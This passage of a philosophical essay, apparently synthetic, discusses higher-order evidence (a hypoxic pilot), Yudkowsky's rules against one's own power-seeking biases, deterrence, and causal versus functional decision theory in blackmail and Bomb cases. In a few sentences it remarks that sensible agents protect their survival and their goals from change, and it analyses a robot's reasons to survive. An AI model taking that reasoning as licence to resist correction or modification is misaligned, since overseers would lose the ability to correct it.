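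Somebody else could easily correct the dogma by lifting the robot over the fence and letting it earn a reward in the street. This works only if the robot treats the record of where it has been as a record of its own actions. Hardened AIXI, which ignores that record and reconstructs what it would have chosen, would conclude that it had obeyed the dogma all along and drive straight back to the car park. The person lifting the robot also needs to know that the street is safe, because a robot with a well-founded fear behaves the same way.

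## The pilot short of oxygen

Nothing the robot sees in the car park gives it a reason to suspect its own prior. People sometimes get a warning that their reasoning may have gone wrong, and philosophers disagree about how they should respond. Their standard example is a pilot in a small, unpressurised aeroplane who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges, does the calculation and becomes 99% confident that she has. Then she notices that she is high enough for the thin air to cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this calculation at this altitude get the right answer only 60% of the time.

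Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* credits the case to an undated manuscript by the philosopher Adam Elga. The literature usually gives the pilot's calculation a 50% success rate, which makes it worthless. At 60% the calculation still has some value, so the pilot has to work out how much.

The pilot's altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on how well she reasons, not on how much fuel is in the tank. Learning that the fuel gauge had stuck would give anyone relying on the reading reason to doubt the result, including a controller on the ground with the same figures. The pilot's altitude gives the controller no reason to doubt his own arithmetic. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, finds this difference between them odd, since we normally expect two people with the same evidence and background beliefs to draw the same conclusion.

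### The calibration rule

The simplest answer is that she should now be 60% confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of this answer, Roger White's calibration rule. Under this rule, your confidence in a conclusion should equal your prior expected reliability about it, where "prior" means independent of the reasoning under suspicion. The pilot may consider her altitude, other pilots' records and how well she slept, but not that her calculation looks right to her. Elga defends the same combination of independence and calibration for people who discover that they disagree.

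The rule needs some care with background frequencies. Let *b* be the proportion of flights like hers that have enough fuel, and *r* the probability that a pilot in her state gets the answer right, whichever answer that is. By Bayes' rule, once she concludes that she has enough, the probability that she does is

$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)(1-r)}$$

If *b* is one half, this probability is *r*, or 60%. If nine flights in ten have enough fuel, it is 93%, and it would still be 86% if she had concluded that she didn't have enough. She would then be relying mostly on how reliably the tanks are filled. The rest of this example assumes even odds, so that her calculation matters.

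Christensen explains why the pilot may not use her calculation as evidence that it is correct. He imagines solving an easy logic puzzle and then hearing that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. In this scenario, he has also watched videos of them insisting that they must be immune because they can just see that their answers are correct. It would be absurd for him to argue the same way, even if he is one of the lucky 20%. This is clearer when more is at stake, since it would seem wrong for him to bet heavily on his answer, or to rely on similar reasoning to prescribe a dose for a critically ill patient without asking a colleague to check it.

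The bad argument ("my answer is right, so the drug hasn't affected me") is not circular in the usual way, since none of its premises assumes that the reasoner is immune to the drug. Christensen therefore thinks that higher-order evidence requires the reasoner to "bracket" some perfectly good reasons, setting them aside even though he is still aware of them. Christensen reports that some people think the reasoner should be no more than 20% confident in his answer, some think he should stay as confident as he was, and others are in between.

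### Holding to the first evidence

The argument for staying sure is that if the pilot calculated correctly, the gauges still support her conclusion, and the oxygen in her blood doesn't affect the fuel in her tank. In an extreme case, the gauge readings might logically guarantee that she has enough fuel, and adding an altimeter reading can't undo that guarantee.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio developed this into a general case against lowering confidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If evidence of impairment can suspend any rule of reasoning, it can also suspend the rule that the pilot should lower her confidence. She then needs a further rule for that situation, and so on. The series either never ends or stops at a rule that no evidence can suspend. But if one rule can be exempt, it is unclear why the ordinary rule of believing what the gauges support can't be. A single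 rule that covered every possible situation would be too large for anyone to grasp.

Christensen accepts part of this. He thinks the pilot should lower her confidence, but that she loses something by doing so, because she can no longer believe what her evidence best supports. He compares her to someone who breaks a promise in order to relieve suffering. Breaking the promise may be the best thing to do, even though keeping promises is still a moral ideal.

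Lasonen-Aarnio's position has an awkward consequence if the pilot also takes the warning seriously. The pilot is then 99% confident that she has enough fuel, but also thinks there is a 40% chance that her instruments, correctly understood, show the opposite. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia: holding a belief that you think you probably or quite possibly shouldn't hold. In effect, she would be thinking "I have enough fuel, but my evidence may well not support that".

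Sophie Horowitz objects that if this combination is reasonable once, it is reasonable many times over, with absurd results. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pilot in five is unaffected by the altitude and always calculates correctly, while the other four are right half the time. Overall, pilots are right 60% of the time. The pilot does ten calculations and counts every answer as correct, because her evidence supports it. Each one doubles the odds that she is unaffected, so they go from 4 to 1 against to 256 to 1 in favour. She is now almost certain that she is unaffected, although she hasn't checked any of her answers against anything else.

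But akrasia is not always a mistake. Timothy Williamson describes an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. Someone who glances at it when it shows 20 past should be most confident of 20, and a little less confident of 19 and 21. But if the hand were at 19 or 21, the evidence would support less confidence in 20 than she has. So she can work out that her confidence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, yet she has no reason to reduce it. Horowitz allows exceptions of this kind, where we can expect the evidence to point away from the truth. We have no such expectation about the pilot's fuel gauges, so the objection still applies to her.

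In later work, Lasonen-Aarnio concedes that something is wrong with a pilot who ignores the warning. The pilot's belief may fit her evidence, but she shows a disposition that will serve her badly in the long run. The disposition is surely what matters to anyone training pilots.

### Planning on the ground

The two sides may be judging different things. Suppose the pilot thinks on Sunday about Monday's flight. She can see that if the gauges give particular readings, she will almost certainly have enough fuel, whether or not she is short of oxygen. Yet on Monday, when she can see both the readings and her altitude, it seems she should be much less sure. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, we would expect the two judgements to match.

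Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, explains the mismatch by distinguishing the results of carrying out a plan from the results of making it. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who plans one will probably spend the holiday unhappy at home. Similarly, "be 99% confident of whatever the gauges support" is an excellent plan if the pilot carries it out, but a pilot who makes that plan will end up 99% confident of whatever she thinks the gauges support.

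We can put numbers on this by giving the pilot a penalty equal to the square of the gap between her confidence in the truth and 100%. If she plans to have confidence *x* in her own conclusion and is right with probability *r*, her average penalty is

$$r(1-x)^2+(1-r)x^2=(x-r)^2+r(1-r)$$

She can't change the second term on the right. The first term is zero only when *x* equals *r*, which is the calibration rule.

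| Planned confidence in her conclusion | Penalty if right (60%) | Penalty if wrong (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.392 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.280 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.240 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

A pilot who could always identify what the gauges support would do far better by being 99% confident of it, with an average penalty of about 0.01. That explains the appeal of Lasonen-Aarnio's view, but this pilot can't always identify what the gauges support. Schoenfield proves the result for every "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning one on which any set of probabilities has a better expected score, calculated using those same probabilities, than any alternative set. The squared penalty is the most familiar such measure.

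Horowitz replies that if we judge plans by their results, the best plan might be to eat a sandwich before reasoning. This is a fair objection to a theory of what evidence supports, but it is less of a problem for the pilot, whose best plan is probably to put on an oxygen mask and then redo the calculation.

### Doubting the doubt

The calibration rule still requires the pilot to read the altimeter, remember the 60% figure and apply it, and hypoxia might impair her ability to do any of these. Schoenfield assumes that hypoxia leaves these abilities intact and sets aside cases where it doesn't.

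In those cases, it isn't clear whether a second doubt should raise or lower her estimate of her own reliability. Suppose she gives only a 60% probability to having judged her condition correctly. If the alternative is that she misread the altimeter and is fine, her expected reliability rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.99, or about 76%. If the alternative is that she is worse off than she thinks and right only half the time, it falls to 56%. She could then doubt her choice between these alternatives, and further reflection won't settle it because she would be reflecting with the same possibly impaired brain.

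The pilot may also come to doubt the calibration rule. If she drops the rule because of that doubt, she loses her reason for doubting it and has to adopt it again. Elga would exempt such basic principles from doubt, much as a reasoner has to keep some rules of inference. Christensen would have her keep following the rule while doubting it, which involves some akrasia. His answer suits a cockpit better, since a pilot can follow a checklist without having an opinion about its merits.

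The regress stops in practice when the pilot can rely on something that thin air doesn't impair, and when using it takes less thought than solving the original problem. Suppose a fuel computer displays only "enough" or "not enough" and is right 99% of the time. If she misreads it one time in twenty, she still gets the right answer about 94% of the time. A book of fuel tables might be just as accurate, but using it would require the sort of reasoning that hypoxia impairs.

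The pilot can also rely on her own earlier judgement. Christensen considers someone who perfectly remembers what he believed before taking the drug, and rightly trusts that memory. The memory might restore his confidence, unless he learns that the drug also distorts memories. The pilot can avoid most of this problem if she wrote a card on Sunday listing the gauge readings that are good enough to fly to Hawaii, because she then has to trust only that the handwriting is hers and that she is reading it correctly.

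Aviation rules work in a similar way. AOPA, an association of pilots, warns that altitude is the most obvious risk factor for hypoxia, and American regulations specify when pilots must have supplemental oxygen. A pilot can follow such a rule by reading an instrument, without first deciding whether she feels impaired, which matters because feeling fine is almost no evidence that she is unimpaired.

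Another person helps most if he is breathing different air. Suppose a controller on the ground gets such calculations right 95% of the time and independently agrees with the pilot. The probability that they are both right is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.02), or about 97%. Agreement from a co-pilot who is as short of oxygen as she is would raise the probability only to 69%, and would not raise it at all if hypoxia led them both to the same mistake. The co-pilot's symptoms may be more useful than his agreement. AOPA's writer recalls a colleague in an altitude chamber whose hands began to tremble slightly. On a real flight, the trembling could have alerted everyone to the danger they shared.

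### Rules against one's own motives

Ambition, like a lack of oxygen, can distort judgement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggests that evolution has given people a tendency to seize power for what they sincerely believe are unselfish reasons, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If someone with such a brain concludes that the tribe would be better off under his rule, his conclusion is weak evidence that it would be.

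Suppose, using invented figures, that one takeover in a hundred would benefit the tribe, and that an ambitious person approves of all of those but also of 30% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 possible takeovers, he approves of 10 good ones and 297 harmful ones, so when he is convinced that he should take over, the probability that he is right is only about 3%.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would be good for the tribe. This sounds like nonsense, and "even when it seems good" would be more accurate. But he expects ambitious people to reply that in their case it really is good, and the odd wording rules out that excuse.

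The rule can be one-sided because this bias has a known direction, whereas hypoxia may push the pilot's answer either way. Yudkowsky imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerate how much anything that benefits them harms others. They would need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen.

He also considers the philosophers' case in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push one person in front of it. A human could reply that nobody with a human brain can be as certain of the facts as the case requires. Yudkowsky regards this as a dodge, because life sometimes forces such choices on people. He follows the prohibition himself, but as a precaution for humans, and he wouldn't impose it on an artificial mind that made well-calibrated estimates and had no tendency towards corruption.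 His readers were less sure that anyone could build such a mind. One reader pointed out that corrupt humans would be writing the program, and another asked what an AI should do if it had good reason to think its own hardware was hostile.

Such rules lead to a worse choice when the agent's calculation is right. The pilot who turns back would have had enough fuel to continue 60% of the time, and the tribe loses the ten takeovers that would have been good for it. Yudkowsky accepts this drawback. He says that a cautious person will sometimes not steal a loaf of bread even though the theft would have helped him more than it hurt the merchant.

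A reader of a later rerun of the post replies that a tribe with the flat rule does better than one that allows cheating whenever it benefits the tribe. The reader offers no evidence, but the claim is right for the tribe in our example, provided good and bad takeovers matter about equally. If the rule had an exception for cases where breaking it would be better, members would use the exception 307 times and be wrong 297 times. The exception would help if members could recognise the good takeovers.

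The calibration rule alone doesn't support an absolute prohibition, because very large stakes can outweigh a low chance of being right. If a good takeover did more than 30 times as much good as a bad one did harm, even a 3% chance of being right would justify the attempt on average. One reader asked Yudkowsky about sacrificing one person to save an astronomical number, and another replied that such high stakes make it even more important not to rely on a plan that merely seems likely to work. The second reader has a point, because an ambitious person's bias can exaggerate the benefits of his rule as easily as their probability.

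Another weakness of fixed rules is that the people who write them can't foresee everything. Suppose the pilot's rule is to turn back whenever she has calculated her fuel at high altitude, and a storm has since closed the airfield behind her. Following the rule could kill her, but a pilot short of oxygen is also a poor judge of whether the storm is a good enough reason to break it. If her radio works, she should leave that decision to the controller.

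## Strategies that accept one's own destruction

A pilot who follows a fixed rule accepts that she will sometimes turn back with plenty of fuel. Other policies can have far worse consequences, because in some circumstances an agent that follows them knowingly goes to its own destruction. An agent can have good reasons to adopt such a policy, but philosophers disagree about whether it should still follow the policy once those circumstances arise.

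### Sacrifice for a goal

Suppose the delivery robot is taking medicine to a village that a flood has cut off. If it goes the long way round, it will survive, and the medicine will arrive in time with probability 0.6. If it drives into the water, the flood will ruin the robot, but the waterproof box holding the medicine will drift to the village in time with probability 0.9.

If the utility function assigns 1 to the medicine arriving in time and 0 to anything else, the water has an expected utility of 0.9 and the long way 0.6, so the robot drives into the water. It gives up nothing it values by doing so, because its survival doesn't appear in its utility function. If the designers had also given survival a value *s*, the long way would have an expected utility of 0.6 + *s*, and the robot would sacrifice itself only if *s* were below 0.3.

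Survival can also matter as a means, since most goals are achieved only if somebody keeps working toward them. For the same reason, a sensible agent usually protects its goals from change. If the robot could make four more deliveries of equal importance, each with a 0.6 chance of success, taking the long way would give an expected 5 × 0.6 = 3 successful deliveries, compared with 0.9 for driving into the water. But if another robot could make the later deliveries just as well, driving into the water would again be better.

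A robot that adds up rewards may choose differently. Suppose it receives 100 points when the village confirms the delivery an hour later. The long way is then worth 60 points and the water nothing, since a wrecked robot collects no points. The robot would go the long way even if that gave the medicine only a 1% chance. Its designers could instead pay it the expected value of the delivery, 90 points, as it lets go of the box. It would then drive into the water unless it expected to earn more than 30 points later by surviving. A reward total can therefore favour sacrifice, but only if the points arrive in time. (Negative rewards can also make an agent seek death, but as an escape and not for the sake of a goal.)

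### Deterrence

In deterrence, an agent gains by being willing to accept destruction and does best if it never has to, whereas the robot in the flood gains something by being destroyed. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed cases of deterrence in the 1960s. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits Schelling and others with finding that someone who wants to deter an opponent may benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. For example, if two robots meet on a narrow bridge and one has no reverse gear, the other has to back up. Similarly, a robber gains nothing by threatening a guard who is known not to have the combination to the safe.

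Kavka gives the example of a small country that deters a larger one from invading because it would resist even if resistance were hopeless. Suppose, using invented figures, that an invasion does 50 units of harm to the small country if it surrenders and 100 if it fights. Once invaded, the small country does better to surrender. But suppose also that the larger country is certain to invade if the small one would surrender, and invades with probability *q* if the small one would fight. The expected harm is then 50 under a policy of surrender and 100*q* under a policy of fighting, so fighting is the better policy whenever *q* is less than one half.

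Kavka asks what such cases mean for an agent that is both rational and morally good. He considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If its enemy destroyed it anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to wipe out the human race. The nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

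Kavka assumes that when enormous harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results. On this assumption, the nation is right to form the intention to retaliate, because this will very probably prevent a disaster, even though it would be wrong to retaliate. But a rational and good agent can't form this intention. Intending to do something requires reasons for doing it, and this agent has reasons only for having the intention. It could promise itself to retaliate, but it would still see conclusive reasons to break the promise when the time came.

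Kavka concludes that it can be right for a good agent to corrupt itself. It might, for example, enter a re-education programme that will leave it caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. He compares such an agent to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the habits of hard-working classmates. Other writers had suggested handing control of the weapons to people eager to punish an attack, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka points out that an agent's own future self can serve the same purpose if the agent first makes that self willing to retaliate.

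Kavka answers the objection that bluffing might be easier by saying that the agent can try to corrupt itself and bluff if the attempt fails. He also concludes that a nation already corrupt enough to retaliate might be wrong to reform. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, since someone who does what is justified keeps his integrity. Kavka replies that a justified act can still make the person who does it worse later.

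### Should the agent carry out the threat?

On Kavka's view, retaliation remains wrong even after the agent has made itself willing to retaliate. David Gauthier defended carrying out the threat in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that an intention and the act that fulfils it have to be judged together. If adopting the intention had the best expected result, including the risk of having to carry it out, then carrying it out is rational too. Suppose that when a country would fight back, the larger country invades only 10% of the time. With a policy of fighting, the small country then loses 10 on average instead of 50. An invasion gives it no new reason to abandon the policy, because it took this possibility into account when it adopted the policy.

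David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sides with Kavka but thinks most of Gauthier's paper is right. He praises Gauthier for separating the paradoxical cases from ordinary deterrence, where carrying out the threat may be sensible. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if an earlier commitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out. If the small country can still surrender when the invaders arrive, the larger country has to consider whether the small country will do so.

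Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* discusses why a rational agent might be unable to mean such a threat. The agent may care about survival above all else, or senseless revenge may be an aim that no truly rational agent can have. The robot in the flood has no special attachment to survival, but revenge still wouldn't help it deliver medicine.

Derek Parfit describes a more extreme remedy in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), based on an idea of Schelling's. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe. The man expects that even if he obeys, the robber will kill the whole family to get rid of the witnesses. So he takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill his children, because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to run away before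 the police arrive.

Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that inviting the robber to shoot was rational. The case supports Kavka and Lewis, who separate the reasons for becoming a certain kind of agent from the reasons for what that agent then does. It is weaker evidence against Gauthier, because his retaliator still understands its plan and chooses to complete it, whereas the drugged man has no plan. The drug affects the man's reasoning, as lack of oxygen affects the pilot's, but the man takes the drug for that effect.

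### Three decision theories

Parfit's man needs a drug because he expects his sober self to give in. Some theorists think a fully rational agent would refuse to give in even without the drug. Whether they are right depends on what an agent should suppose when it considers an action.

In causal decision theory, the agent considers what each action would cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises this as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." In evidential decision theory, one form of which joint AIXI follows, the agent treats its action as evidence about the outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third theory, in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent considers what would happen if the function gave each possible output everywhere it is computed or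 predicted.

If *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* what the agent has observed and *F* its decision procedure, the three theories choose the action *a* that maximises

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{evidential:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[V\mid a,\,x]\\
\text{causal:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[V\mid \mathrm{do}(a),\,x]\\
\text{functional:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[V\mid \mathrm{do}(F(x)=a)]
\end{aligned}$$

The "do" means that the agent imagines setting something to a given value and changing whatever depends on it, while leaving the rest alone. In the last line, *x* appears only as the input to *F*. A functional agent uses its observation to identify which of its possible decisions it is making, but doesn't rule out worlds in which it would have observed something else.

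In Newcomb's problem, causal agents choose differently from evidential and functional agents. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential and functional agents take only the closed box, because they expect $990,000 from doing so and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't affect what is already in the closed box.

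The evidential and functional agents disagree when a correlation doesn't involve a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose a lesion in the arteries makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent won't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The causal and functional agents smoke, because whether they have the lesion doesn't depend on their choice or on a prediction of it.

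In another of Parfit's puzzles, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to save it if it will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential agents would keep the money once they were in the city, so they can't honestly promise to pay. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent that wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average, because the driver rescues it only when she misjudges it. An agent that would pay loses about $11,000 on average. A functional agent pays, even though it is already safe by then.

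*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Levinstein, bases its case for the functional theory on problems in which an agent's death depends on a prediction. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will be in and will go there. A causal agent that expects to stay in Damascus would rather be in Aleppo, but once it expects to go to Aleppo, it would rather stay. If Death's predictions never fail and the journey costs money, evidential and functional agents stay in Damascus and avoid the expense.

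According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), only a handful of academic decision theorists accept functional decision theory.

### Blackmail that kills

Following this theory costs an agent $1,000 when it pays the driver, but can get it destroyed when somebody threatens it. Suppose a blackmailer has a device that will destroy both her and the agent within a day unless the agent pays her $1,000. She can't stop the device once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

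Suppose also that she always threatens agents that would pay, and that death counts as a loss of 10,000,000. A policy of paying then costs 1,000. If she threatens refusers with probability *q*, a policy of refusing costs 10,000,000*q* on average. Refusing is the better policy only if

$$10{,}000{,}000\,q<1{,}000,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

| How often she threatens refusers | Average cost of refusing | Cost of paying |
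|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Once the device is running, a causal agent compares a loss of 1,000 with a loss of 10,000,000 and pays. So does an evidential agent, because it has already taken into account that the threat has arrived. A functional agent compares the policies in the table. It pays a blackmailer who threatens one refuser in a hundred, but refuses to pay one who threatens only one in a million, even though refusing will destroy it.

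The agent could easily get *q* wrong. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the expected loss from refusing is ten times the loss from paying, yet more than a third of refusers would face no threats in a thousand encounters. Like the robots that kept crossing the hostile crowd, a surviving refuser needs an outside observer to count the agents that didn't survive.

Refusing occasionally might be enough to deter blackmail. Schelling wrote about threats that leave something to chance, and here the chance can be very small. Suppose the agent refuses one time in 5,000, and the blackmailer also counts her own death as a loss of 10,000,000. Threatening the agent gains her about 1,000 but carries an expected loss of 2,000, so she does better not to threaten it. If she does anyway, the agent loses about 3,000 on average, including its small risk of death. This policy is therefore better than always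 paying if it cuts the frequency of threats to less than a third of what it would be otherwise. But the blackmailer has to know the odds, and the agent has to be willing to die if the random draw selects refusal, whereas a causal agent would ignore the draw and pay.

### When the predictor is never wrong

A blackmailer who never makes a mistake starts the device if and only if the agent would pay, so she doesn't start it if the agent would refuse. A case in which a refuser sees the device running and decides what to do is therefore contradictory. It can't show that refusing is a mistake, because anything follows from a contradiction.

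The story is consistent for an agent that pays, since it receives the threat, loses 1,000 and lives. With a perfect predictor, the choice is therefore between losing 1,000 and never hearing from the blackmailer. If an agent determined to refuse still finds the device running, it should conclude that something in the description is wrong. The blackmailer may be fallible, the device may be fake, or the agent may exist only in a simulation that the blackmailer is using to make her prediction.

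A reader made this point in reply to Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed the paper on the functional theory for a journal and advised against publishing it without major revisions. The reader argued that almost all of Schwarz's cases against the theory are impossible if the predictors are perfect, and unlikely if they are nearly perfect. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors all along, so his objection is about the one refuser in a million that does receive a threat.

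### Paying one dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay one dollar. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably but not perfectly, and you know you will never face such a situation again. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, because agents that refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz finds this insane, since nothing you do now can undo the threat you have already received. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

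One supporter of the functional theory, whose reply Schwarz discusses, argues that "you" in the story might be only a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer considers when making a prediction. If you would refuse, the threat probably never becomes real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among agents that have received a threat, those that pay do far better. Functional agents do better overall only if we also count how rarely they receive threats. He agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should count this, but the result still depends on the environment. For example, somebody might reward causal agents and punish functional ones.

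Another of Schwarz's examples concerns a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If followers of the theory didn't have children in this situation, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. If he follows the theory too, he therefore has children, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that. An agent who followed causal decision theory would stay childless and be happier.

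### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill designed a case to make the refuser's position look as bad as possible. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and left it empty otherwise. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, she explains that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left.

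Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. A functional agent takes Left and burns. It reasons that if its decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would have chosen Left too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb. As a policy, taking Left carries a 1 in 10^24 risk of death and otherwise saves $100. By this calculation, Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing $10^26.

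MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb. Taking Left therefore violates a principle he proposes, Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring to choose the best one.

Abram Demski, who worked on embedded agents and trust, replied in the comments that the agent is like a gambler who made a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and lost. He thinks that a decision problem should include how agents get into it, and that a strategy should be judged over all the ways the problem could have gone. Without the predictor, the agent only has to choose between burning and paying $100, and an agent that follows functional decision theory pays.

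The comparison with the gambler isn't perfect, because he has already lost, while you can still save your life for $100. But if you would pay, the simulation would almost certainly have shown this, so you could expect to find a bomb nearly every time. Only agents that would take Left even after seeing a bomb are likely to avoid finding one.

Another reader noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, you can plan to take Left if it is empty and Right if there is a bomb in Left. The predictor will then predict Left, so you will almost never see a bomb. If you do, you will know that the predictor made a mistake, and you can take Right and pay the $100. An agent that follows updateless decision theory does the same, because it sticks to the best plan made in advance.

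If the simulated agent sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are that agent or the real one. A selfish agent might take Right, reasoning that its choice makes no difference to it in the simulation, which will end anyway, and that taking Left in reality means burning. An updateless agent can't reason this way, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". It takes Left for the same kind of reason that the robot drives into the flood. A further comment connects this selfishness with the pursuit of reward, since an agent that wants its own reward cares about one particular place in the world.

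Before opening its eyes, a selfish agent would still want to commit to taking Left. But one reader was unsure how to answer an agent that says it never made that commitment and now prefers to live, and another agreed that it would be rational for such an agent to take Right.

### Judging the policy or the act

MacAskill thinks that the functional theory confuses the question of which act is best with the question of how best to make decisions. In chess, the aim is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows sound rules about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, the best way to make decisions may not be to ask at every step which act is best. He suggests applying causal decision theory separately to each thing being evaluated, including acts and dispositions. It may be best to be disposed to refuse blackmail, even though paying is the best act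 if someone makes the threat anyway. An agent with the best disposition will then sometimes do the wrong thing, as in Kavka's account of retaliation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal agent would choose to stop following causal decision theory in future problems if it had the chance. If it learned that it would meet a blackmailer who almost never threatens refusers, it would install a program that always refuses. They find it odd to call a theory correct if its followers should abandon it as soon as possible. They also point out that committing oneself takes foresight and resources, whereas a functional agent acts as it would have committed itself to act.

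MacAskill answers that no theory is the best to follow in every world. If people burned functional agents at the stake, it would be better to follow another theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because the agents suffer for how they decide and not for what they do or would do, but they admit they have no precise definition of a fair problem. Demski thinks the difficulty is manageable for one agent playing against chance, because one can draw the whole problem as a tree of moves and choose the strategy with the best expected result. The causal agent's strategy meets an additional requirement, that it remain the best from every point in the tree where the agent might find itself. A refuser's strategy fails this requirement at the point where the device is running.

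*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes leaving the theory of rational choice as it is and treating the reason to refuse blackmail or to take Left as a reason to cooperate with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same. This makes refusing easier to understand, but a past self that never thought about blackmail has not asked for cooperation.

A more practical weakness of the functional theory is that an agent following it has to know which predictions depend on its decision procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory on the grounds that an agent and a predictor that compute the same function must reach the same answer. But MacAskill notes that a predictor doesn't have to compute that function. She might predict a person's choice from whether he is English or Scottish. If a blackmailer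 predicts what robots will do only from which factory built them, a functional agent may have no reason to refuse, because her prediction doesn't depend on its choice, just as the lesion doesn't depend on smoking.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two machines compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, but different functions if it has the same meaning. Demski accepts that the functional theory lacks a satisfactory account of what depends on an algorithm's output, but he thinks other decision theories will have the same problem with agents that are computer programs.

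Schwarz would avoid the problem by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent with strong pride may prefer ruining its blackmailer to paying her, so it refuses without any special theory of choice. In the lethal case, it would have to value revenge at more than 9,999,000, almost as much as its life. It would then deter a blackmailer who can see what it wants, much like Kavka's corrupted nation. But it would also refuse a careless blackmailer who threatens one refuser in a hundred, whereas a functional agent would pay her and live.
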